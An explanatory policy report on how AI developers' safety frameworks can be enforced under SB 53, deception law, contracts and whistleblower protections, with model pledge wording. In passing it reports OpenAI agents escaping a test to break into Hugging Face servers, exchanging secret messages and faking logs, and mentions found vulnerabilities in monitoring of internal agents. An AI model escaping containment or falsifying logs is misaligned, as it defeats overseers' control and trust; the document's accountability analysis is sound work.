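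OpenAI may soon replace the clause. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to rate its new model Astra (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

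### The right to change the promise

A company that keeps an unlimited right to change its promise has arguably promised nothing. Lawyers call such a promise illusory, because the company can do whatever it wants without breaking it.

In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a customer sued the video rental chain for revealing her rentals on Facebook. Blockbuster's terms sent disputes to arbitration, but they also let the company change any term at any time. A federal court in Texas held that the arbitration agreement was illusory because Blockbuster could have rewritten it even for disputes that had already begun. That ruling hurt the company, but an illusory promise about safety usually hurts the customer, who cannot enforce it.

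California's courts are more reluctant to find a promise unenforceable. In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell told its managers that if it cut their jobs it would retrain them for others, and that this policy would last unless a change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992 without claiming that any such change had occurred. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court said that an unqualified right to modify a contract would make it unenforceable. But it held that Pacific Bell's promise was enforceable, because the company could withdraw it only after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without taking away benefits that employees had already earned. Pacific Bell had met those conditions, so it won, four to three.

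A court might treat a safety framework in a customer's contract the same way. The developer would have to follow the framework until it gave the customer reasonable notice, which would allow the customer time to find another supplier. After that, the developer could drop the safeguard.

The FTC has gone further when a company applied a new policy to people who had dealt with it under the old one. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the ages and sex of customers' children. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and kept renting the information it had already collected.

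The FTC alleged that Gateway acted deceptively by renting out the information while the old promise was still on its website, and unfairly by applying the new policy to information collected under the old one, even though the new policy disclosed the practice. Gateway settled in 2004. The order required it to get customers' express consent before applying any material change to information it already held, and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The case set no binding precedent because it never went before a judge, but in February 2024 the FTC cited the same principle when it warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms so they could train models on customers' data.

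That reasoning is harder to apply to safety promises. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information and could not take it back. Most safety promises are about models that do not exist yet, and a customer who dislikes a change can usually cancel. The FTC's best case would involve customers who had paid for a year's access because of a particular safeguard and lost that safeguard after a month. Even then, the order might require only a refund or the customers' consent to the change. The people most at risk from a missing safeguard may never have dealt with the company, so nobody would ask for their consent.

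Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise. SB 53 helps with this by requiring large developers to publish and justify material changes.

The justification also creates some legal risk for the company. Suppose the company writes that new research made a safeguard unnecessary, but its internal messages show that it dropped the safeguard to meet a launch date. The attorney general could argue that the justification was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits. A company that gave the launch date as its reason would be safe from that claim.

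The statute does not define a "material" change, so the company initially decides which changes to announce. It also does not require the company to keep old versions online, so someone else may have to save them for comparison. Unlike the Gateway order, it does not require consent from customers or anyone else.

### The same words under three laws

The three clauses below come from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and run from firmest to weakest. None would be a contract by itself, so the last column assumes that a hospital has bought access to OpenAI's models under a contract that incorporates the framework.

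| Clause | Deception law | SB 53 | The hospital's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights "are protected through encryption (at rest and in transit)" | Middling | Strong | Strong |
| If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards | Middling | Middling | Weak |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Weak | Almost none | Almost none |

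The encryption clause is a factual statement, so under SB 53 the attorney general could treat an unencrypted copy of an unreleased model's weights as a breach. OpenAI's best defence would be that the clause is part of a list of "appropriate" security measures, so encryption is only an example of what it might do. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "are protected". In a deception case, OpenAI could argue that customers don't care how it stores its own unreleased models. The hospital could prove a breach of contract without showing that customers care, but it might be unable to show any loss.

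The deployment clause states a clear consequence but is vague about what triggers it. If OpenAI judged a model's risk unacceptable and released it anyway, it would have broken SB 53, and it might also have deceived customers who took the clause to mean that OpenAI does not sell models it considers too dangerous. OpenAI also says that it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, so if that document were missing, the attorney general could prove a breach without arguing about the level of risk. The hospital has the hardest task if it thinks OpenAI's assessment was wrong, because a judge may decide that "acceptable" gives the court no standard for judging the model.

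Under the third clause, OpenAI could go for years without consulting an outside expert and still comply with SB 53. The hospital has no claim either, because a promise that one "may" do something is illusory. A deception claim is slightly more promising because deception law considers the impression a statement creates. If OpenAI put this sentence on a sales page next to the names of well-known biologists, many readers would assume that those biologists had tested the model. If no one had, OpenAI might be liable despite the word "may".

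A clause can also be easy to enforce under SB 53 but very hard to enforce under deception law. OpenAI promises to record material updates to the framework in a changelog and publish them within 30 days. Under SB 53, the attorney general could prove a breach by checking the dates. But deception law covers only promises likely to affect consumers' choices, and hardly anyone would choose a chatbot because of this promise.

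### Why a careful company might still hedge

Some hedges reflect real uncertainty. Developers do not know exactly which test score shows that a model could help someone make a weapon, and people may find ways to get more out of a model after its release. OpenAI's framework acknowledges this by treating a single round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. A fixed numerical limit could prove too lax or too strict within a year, and a company legally bound to it would then have to follow a bad rule or break the law.

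Emergencies are another reason to allow some flexibility in a promise. Suppose a developer promises that outsiders will test every new version for 30 days before release, then discovers that criminals can easily get around the filters in the version already on sale. Keeping the promise would leave the dangerous version in use for another month unless the company withdrew it, which could cut off hospitals and other customers that depend on it. An exception for urgent security fixes would be safer, and it could be much narrower than a phrase like "as appropriate".

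Hedges can also be more honest than firm promises. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says that training the company's most advanced models should require structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI would be difficult. No court could enforce that aspiration, but OpenAI would have misled people if it had claimed it could already prove its training runs safe. The Cigna ruling gives companies a legal reason to be this frank, since cautious statements are less likely to mislead.

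Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain. They think the current frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. But SB 53 now uses the frameworks to hold companies to account, and a company can cite uncertainty to justify vagueness about things that are not uncertain, such as whether it will consult an outside expert.

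A developer can also promise a specific response to uncertainty about a model's abilities. OpenAI says, as an example of its past caution, that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule this out. If it had promised to do so whenever it could not rule this out, the attorney general could enforce that promise without proving how dangerous the model was.

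## How would a breach come to light?

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a framework, a system card or a reason for changing its policy, but it is much harder to check what the company did. If a developer reports in a system card that a model passed a test for help with biological weapons, outsiders can't see the test logs or any email in which a manager decided to skip the test. Some breaches have effects outside the company, as when Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents on its servers, but a skipped test usually doesn't.

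Evidence of what a company did therefore comes mostly from its staff, from auditors and evaluators it lets in, and from documents that investigators force it to hand over. Staff often provide the first evidence, because investigators need a reason to look. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave regulators and Congress internal documents, including the company's own research on how Instagram affected teenagers. State attorneys general opened an investigation that autumn. In 2023 more than 40 of them sued the company, by then called Meta, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about safety.

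### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives its main whistleblower protections to "covered employees", defined in AGORA's copy of the statute as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this definition could cover a few specialists in catastrophic risk or a large share of the workforce, including everyone who works on information security.

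A covered employee can report either of two things, given reasonable cause to believe it:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated SB 53, for example by not following its own framework.

The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not expressly protect reports to journalists, campaign groups, or outside evaluators.

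Under SB 53, employees can report a danger even if the company has broken no law, but the danger must meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that this threshold will deter people from reporting, since hardly anyone can estimate the toll of a new kind of accident in advance.

Employees covered by California's AI safety law can report a broken framework or a catastrophic danger before anything goes wrong. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but that seems to be a misreading. Although most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, that definition determines who is covered, not what they may report.

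The newspaper is more reliable on who lost protection. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but legislators removed them in the last weeks before the bill passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies feared their trade secrets would leak if too many people qualified. That concern is reasonable for public disclosures but weaker for confidential reports to the attorney general. Excluding contractors matters because developers often use them to look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

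Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company. An employee who makes a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, but none of them sees a report that accuses them. A board that has received a report will find it hard to claim later that it did not know about the problem.

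LawAI describes weaknesses in the channel. The statute does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, which may be easier when only a few people know about a particular test. The company could also put its own lawyers in charge of the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation, so someone who makes a sincere but poorly founded report might not be protected.

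Employees who are not "covered" can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a manager. Before 2026, breaking a safety framework was often not illegal, so this section did not help much. SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so even a receptionist is protected when reporting a suspected breach. This protection may do more for enforcement than the special rules for covered employees.

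### What an employee can win

An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that their report was a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. Without this rule, an employee would have to disprove whatever reason the company gave.

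A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, for example to reinstate the employee. In deciding, the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI notes that it is at most $10,000 per violation, which Anthropic earned about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. A private suit could cost a company more. However, Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for not providing compensatory or punitive damages and predicts litigation over what employees can recover.

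### An engineer who sees a skipped test

Suppose a large developer states in its framework that before every release, its staff will test whether the finished model can help with biological weapons. An engineer who runs the company's testing computers sees that nobody tested the final version of one model, but the company states in the system card that it completed every test in its framework.

The engineer has good reason to believe that the company broke SB 53 twice, by not following its framework and by publishing a misleading statement. Her belief has to be reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong, so she should first check whether the test ran on some other system. She does not have to show that the model is dangerous.

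Her job is to keep computers running, so a court might decide that she is not a covered employee. Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects her for making this report either way. It has the same burden of proof and also allows injunctions and legal fees. But if she isn't covered, she might not have access to the anonymous channel.

She could report the omission to her manager, even if the manager ordered it. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that reporting a violation to an employer is protected even if the employer already knows about it. She could also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

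An employee who reports a breach needs to be careful about which documents she copies. Federal trade secrets law protects someone who gives secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. But if she copies thousands of unrelated files, the company can say it dismissed her for the copying, not the report.

Her report might not prove the breach by itself, but it would show the attorney general which model, test and logs to ask for. A subpoena for one week's logs is much harder to resist than one for everything the company knows about safety.

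Her protection also depends on how the promise is worded. If the framework said that the company tests for biological risks "as appropriate", skipping the test might not break any law. She would then be protected only if she was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe on the scale the statute requires. A freelance tester who saw the same thing would generally have no protection under either law, even if the promise was firm.

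### Whistleblower laws elsewhere

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law (section 1102.5) | Employees | Violations of law |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 |
| New York's general law (Labor Law section 740) | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
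| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | The same group as under SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 315 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses in AI, and serious dangers to the public |
| Federal securities law | Mainly employees, though anyone can send a tip | Violations of securities law |
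| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |

New York's frontier AI law relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, which is broader than California's SB 53. A danger to a single person can be enough, so a whistleblower does not have to predict 50 deaths. Illinois copied California's narrower approach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the duty to follow a framework starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the Illinois act takes effect. Until then, a developer that breaks its framework will not violate the act by doing so.

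Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide and stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to cover everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement, which would include many outside evaluators. In January 2026, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* described the federal proposals as stalled. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

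Securities law is the only one of these that offers a substantial reward. If a tip leads the SEC to collect more than $1 million in sanctions, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money. People can report anonymously through a lawyer. But the tip has to concern a violation of securities law, such as a company telling investors it had completed tests that it had skipped.

The EU directive also protects some people who go public, for instance when authorities fail to act on a report or the public faces imminent danger. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a secure online channel for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. The directive's protection has applied to those reports since August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel, but European law may not help her much if her Californian employer then fires her.

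### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate hearing that the agreement also barred people from telling anyone they had signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million.

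Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, credited the company for the change but said employees might still fear being "fired and sued for damages".

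In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces. They wanted companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. A hotline to the company would not give employees the access to regulators and independent experts that the signatories wanted.

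In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements made staff seek the company's consent before giving information to regulators and give up any right to a whistleblower reward. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. SEC rules forbid even privately held companies to obstruct whistleblowers. In 2023 the agency fined one such company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing staff waive such rewards. In summer 2024, senators also asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers.

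SB 53 would now prohibit an agreement that stopped a covered employee from reporting a breach to the attorney general. It does not clearly prohibit one that stops former staff from criticising the company in public, so a developer could still pay them not to, as long as it let them report breaches through official channels.

Employees who report problems internally also take risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company had formally warned him for sharing a memo on its weak security with the board, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. At the time, weak security was not necessarily illegal. Today a similar memo could be a protected report if it showed that OpenAI was not following the security measures in its framework.

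Courts may soon consider such a case at another developer. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in June that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, had sued the company in California. Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety in its chatbot Grok. He left in September 2025 (Sizov, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026), before SB 53 took effect.

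### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)).

A week later the researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said the company told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he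 removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rules they broke. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

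The researchers might have trouble using SB 53 even if their account is accurate. They probably count as covered employees, but METR is a private organisation, and the law doesn't protect disclosures to it. They would have a stronger claim if they had also told a manager that OpenAI was breaking SB 53 or creating a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. Neither side has publicly described such a report to a manager.

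The researchers also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Staff who cannot tell what could get them dismissed may decide not to speak to evaluators, who depend on candid staff to learn what a company's documents leave out.

### What other evidence can prove

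| Source | What it can prove | What usually stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| System card | What the company claimed, and when | Raw test results and redacted passages |
| Incident report | That the company knew about an incident by a certain date | The report itself |
| Outside evaluator's report | What a model can do, or what happened in an incident | Anything the company did not show the evaluator or allow it to publish |
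| Subpoena | What staff did, knew and told one another | Legal advice, and often everything else until someone uses it in court |

A system card shows what a developer says it did, but it is poor evidence of what the developer actually did. If the card omits an assessment that SB 53 requires, the omission alone can be a breach. Otherwise, the attorney general needs other evidence to check the card against, such as evidence that test logs are missing.

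SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from California's public records law, so campaigners cannot use that law to obtain them. Officials may, however, share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish an anonymized annual summary. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

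Outside researchers can discover what a company has not disclosed, especially when its models leave traces on other people's systems. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited researchers who had investigated the hijacking of a German website. Their findings suggested that OpenAI had learned of the hijacking by June, the month before the Hugging Face attack, and had cut off access. The letter asked why OpenAI had not disclosed this.

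An evaluator working inside the company can see much more, but only with the company's permission. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in revealed the agents' secret messages and faked logs. But as Casar, a member of Congress, noted in a letter to OpenAI, it left open "whether this was part of a broader pattern". Unlike an evaluator, a regulator can demand that the company hand over the records that would settle such a question. It can also ask for the evaluator's own files. From 2028, large developers must send Illinois's attorney general a redacted copy of their yearly audit report.

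Companies do not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress. Representative Casar's office published a letter complaining that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs. In a later letter, Casar said the company was unwilling to provide what members had asked for, and gave it until 15 September. A congressional committee could issue a subpoena, as state attorneys general already have.

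As a first step, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to keep all material related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A company that destroys records after such a warning risks court penalties, and a judge may let jurors assume the records would have hurt its case.

Alabama then issued a subpoena covering the break-in and any similar unauthorised activity by OpenAI's models that July (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the state asked for the names of staff who had raised safety concerns. OpenAI also had to list every document it held back as legally privileged and swear that it had concealed nothing. The names would lead investigators to some of the best witnesses but could also expose people who had complained in confidence. The subpoena states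 no penalty for ignoring it, so Alabama might have to ask a judge to enforce it.

California's experience shows how slow this can be. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When he sued in November, he still alleged that OpenAI had withheld information about its incidents. His complaint gives only one side, and a company can have lawful reasons to redact documents or object to a broad request. But a judge can penalise OpenAI if it refuses a court order to release the details.

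## How can campaigners word a demand so that it can be enforced later?

Campaigners should ask for promises whose breach would be visible from outside the company, because subpoenas are slow and whistleblowers take risks. Campaigners have the most influence while a company still wants their approval, and much less after something has gone wrong.

AI campaigners have little experience of enforcing promises, but animal-welfare groups have spent about a decade following up companies' pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, more than 1,000 of those pledges were due in 2025 alone. No special law backs the pledges, but they show which wording lets a company get out of its commitment.

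### Which document should carry the promise?

The same sentence can be binding in one document and nearly worthless in another.

| Document | What campaigners gain | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | California's attorney general can seek a penalty for a breach, whether or not any customer read the promise | Nobody else can seek the penalty, and the company can rewrite the framework |
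| EU safety framework | The AI Office sees the full text and can demand evidence | Breaking the framework is not illegal in itself, and the public may see only a summary |
| Customer terms or a sales page | Prosecutors can use deception law, and customers may be able to sue | Customers usually need a loss, and the terms may cap what they recover |
| Securities filing | Investors can sue if the statement is false, so directors have a reason to check it | The money goes to investors, and a later change of policy does not make an accurate filing false |
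| Agreement with a government | A public body can enforce the terms and may have a right to see records | The government can decide not to enforce them, or agree to weaken them |
| Signed contract with campaigners, staff or customers | Whoever signs can sue or go to arbitration, and the company cannot change the terms alone | The company must want something in return |

The SB 53 framework is usually the best place to start for a large developer's promise about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. A promise added to that document would create a duty in California, and European campaigners could quote it to the AI Office.

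A promise about privacy or children's safety is better placed on a sales page or in customer terms than in an SB 53 framework, because those frameworks deal with catastrophic risk. The same is true of any promise from a developer too small to be required by SB 53 to follow a framework.

A company can put one promise in several documents, but the wording should match. If the sales page covers "every model" and the framework covers "every new frontier model", the company's lawyers will rely on the narrower phrase. Campaigners should also agree with the company on which documents will contain the promise before they announce a victory, because the same words may create no legal duty in a blog post or voluntary safety policy.

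### The parts of an enforceable promise

A promise needs six parts to be enforceable, and cage-free pledges show what can happen when one is missing. Several examples in this section come from a campaigners' press release about ten international companies, published in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026).

- **Who acts.** The promise should name the company that will carry it out and the officer responsible. In 2016 Canada's largest grocers made their cage-free pledge through a trade association. Mercy For Animals (2025) found that, two months before the deadline, no major grocer had fulfilled it or published a clear plan. A joint announcement may leave a prosecutor without a statement from any one company to quote.
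- **What triggers the duty.** This should be an event that leaves a dated record, such as the day staff outside the testing team first get access to a model. Any condition should be in the text from the start. The grocery chain Kroger explained its missed deadline by saying that customers were slow to buy cage-free eggs. Good Ventures' *Crunch time for cage-free* replies that Kroger had promised to stop selling the other kind, not to wait and see what customers bought.
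- **What the company must do.** The definition should exclude easy ways to score well. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels are "aligned" with its egg pledge, but this includes hotels that serve no eggs. An AI developer could similarly report that it tested "100% of covered models" after deciding which models to cover.
- **What record it must publish.** The bakery company Grupo Bimbo gives one figure for Europe, Asia and Africa together, so nobody can tell how it is doing in Asia. A developer should report on each model separately, not give an average for the year.
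- **Who verifies it.** A cage-free pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that it is, Faunalytics explains, whereas a similar pledge on chickens raised for meat requires third-party verification. For AI, the promise should give a named evaluator, or a defined kind of evaluator, access to the underlying logs and the right to publish its conclusion.
- **How the promise may change.** Without this part, a company can remove any of the others.

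Some of these parts are very easy for a company to carry out. Publishing a date, for example, is much easier than delaying a release. Campaigners who cannot get a firm promise about safety itself can still ask for one about records.

### A clause for changing the promise

SB 53 lets a developer publish a material change up to 30 days afterwards. A better clause would require notice beforehand:

> We will publish any change to this policy, with the old wording beside the new, at least 30 days before it takes effect. We will explain our reasons for it and the evidence we relied on. The change will not reduce the safeguards on any model we have already released. These rules also apply to changes to this paragraph.

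The clause's last sentence prevents a company from deleting the notice period and then removing the safeguard without notice. If this clause were in an SB 53 framework, the attorney general could treat a change without notice as a failure to comply with the framework.

The protection for released models is less secure. After giving 30 days' notice, a company could remove the paragraph and argue that SB 53 binds it only to its current framework. Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking the company to write in each system card, "Version 5 of our framework will apply to this model for as long as we offer it." Customers would then have a promise about the product they bought, which the company could not withdraw simply by publishing version 6. A contract is safer still, because the other party would have to agree to any change.

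The clause also needs an exception for emergencies, such as a filter that criminals have learned to get around:

> We may make an urgent change sooner if waiting would increase the risk of serious harm. We will publish the change and our reasons within five days. It will expire after 60 days unless we adopt it under the normal rules.

Competition is not a reason for an urgent change under this wording, and the expiry date stops a temporary exception from becoming permanent.

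### A worked example: testing before internal use

Developers use their most advanced models themselves for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. A promise that covers only public release does not apply during this period.

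SB 53 requires a framework to address the decision to use a model "extensively internally", as the text on Public.Law shows, but leaves the details to the company. OpenAI's framework applies its risk process to internal models only "in some cases", and contains a sentence about tests it "may from time to time conduct". A pledge with similar hedges might read:

> We may from time to time test models before internal use, as appropriate.

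Suppose the developer lets 400 engineers use a new model on 1 February and finishes testing it on 3 March. The developer has not broken this pledge, and would not have broken it even if it had never tested the model.

The first step is to replace the permission with a duty:

> We will test every new frontier model for catastrophic risk before we use it extensively inside the company.

The developer now has a commitment it could break, but it can argue that use by 400 engineers out of 5,000 staff is not "extensive", or that a few quick checks in January counted as testing.

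The second step defines the trigger and the act:

> Before more than 50 people can use a new frontier model, our safety team will complete every test in Appendix A on that version. If a result crosses a limit in Appendix A, only the safety team may use the model until the safeguards listed there are working. A model counts as new after each stage of further training.

The developer has clearly broken this version, because 400 people had access a month before the tests were complete. The number 50 is only an example, so campaigners should ask engineers what number would separate a testing team from general use. They can borrow other triggers from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which anyone may copy freely. It suggests lighter tests after each stage of further training, before new teams get access, and before the model receives new tools or runs significant internal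 operations. This is sensible because a full assessment after every small update could take longer than the update.

But an outsider still would not know when the engineers got access. The third step therefore adds a record and someone to check it:

> Within 14 days after the model passes 50 users, our chief safety officer will send California's Office of Emergency Services a signed statement. It will give the date and result of each test and the date the 51st person received access. We will publish the statement when we release the model or after six months, whichever comes first. Within 60 days of publication, an outside evaluator with access to our test logs and access records will report publicly whether the statement is accurate.

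The amendment clause and its emergency exception would follow. The six-month delay addresses developers' reasonable objection that an immediate announcement would tell competitors about an unreleased model. Large developers already have to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so they could send the new statement with it.

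With this wording, the developer in the example has to admit the breach, omit the statement or sign a false one. This table shows how each version would fare if it appeared in the developer's SB 53 framework, on its sales page or in a hospital's contract.

| Version | Deception law | SB 53 | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weak, unless the rest of the page implies that the company always tests | Almost no possible breach | Almost certainly illusory |
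| After step one | Possible if the company did no testing | A clear breach if there was no testing, otherwise a dispute over "extensively" | The same dispute, though the company must use any discretion in good faith |
| After step two | The claim is easier to prove false, but customers may not care about internal use | A clear breach, if the attorney general can get the dates | A clear breach, but the hospital may have lost nothing |
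| After step three | A false published statement is a claim of fact, though customers must still care about it | The late test is a breach, and a missing or false statement is another | The hospital can use the statement as evidence, but still needs a remedy |

Better wording therefore helps most under SB 53. It cannot make customers care about what happens before a model goes on sale, so campaigners who want to use deception law should choose a promise about the product being sold.

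The hospital can solve its problem by writing a remedy into the contract. The contract could let the hospital cancel without charge and recover its last three months' fees if the developer misses a test. California courts generally enforce an agreed sum in a business contract if it was reasonable when the parties signed, but not one that merely punishes a breach.

Even the final version would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A campaigner worried about escapes needs a separate clause on containment, such as a promise that no test machine will have a route to the public internet. That clause could use the same signed statement.

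### Signed statements about what the company has done

A broken promise is hard to call a lie, because the company can say that circumstances changed. A statement about the past is simply accurate or inaccurate:

> On 3 March 2027 my team completed all 14 tests in Appendix A on model Y. Nobody outside my team used model Y before that date. I checked both facts against our test logs and access records.

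A single access record from February would prove the second sentence false, whereas people would argue about what counts as rigorous in "We test our models rigorously."

SB 53's ban on misleading statements allows a good-faith defence, but that would do little for an officer who falsely wrote that she had checked the logs. Before signing, a careful officer will also ask the engineers to confirm the facts in writing, which gives them a chance to object and leaves documents that the attorney general can request.

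American financial law uses signed statements in a similar way. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies certify their financial reports. Knowingly certifying a report that does not comply carries up to 10 years in prison. The first chief executive to face trial over such a certification was Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth. He blamed his subordinates for the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew the reports did not comply, and his signature alone did not prove that. The attorney general would have an easier task under SB 53, because an honest belief is no defence if it was unreasonable.

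The company should have to make a statement for every model, on a fixed schedule, even when it has skipped something. Otherwise it could sign only when it had nothing bad to report. The officer who signs should use "to the best of my knowledge" only if the statement describes what she did to find out.

Outsiders can check claims of this kind if the company gives them access. METR has reviewed particular sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. It would therefore be hard for a company to claim that such checks are impossible, but Anthropic allowed these voluntarily and could refuse future ones.

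### How animal-welfare campaigners follow up

Companies had fulfilled 92% of cage-free pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89% a year before, according to the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal-welfare groups (Sarfas, 2025, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*).

That is a high rate for promises that hardly anyone could enforce in court, but it probably overstates what voluntary pledges can achieve. The figure relies on the companies' own announcements, and it counts companies rather than hens, so a small café chain matters as much as a supermarket group. Laws have also contributed to the rate, since 11 American states now restrict battery cages (The Humane League, *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals*, 2026).

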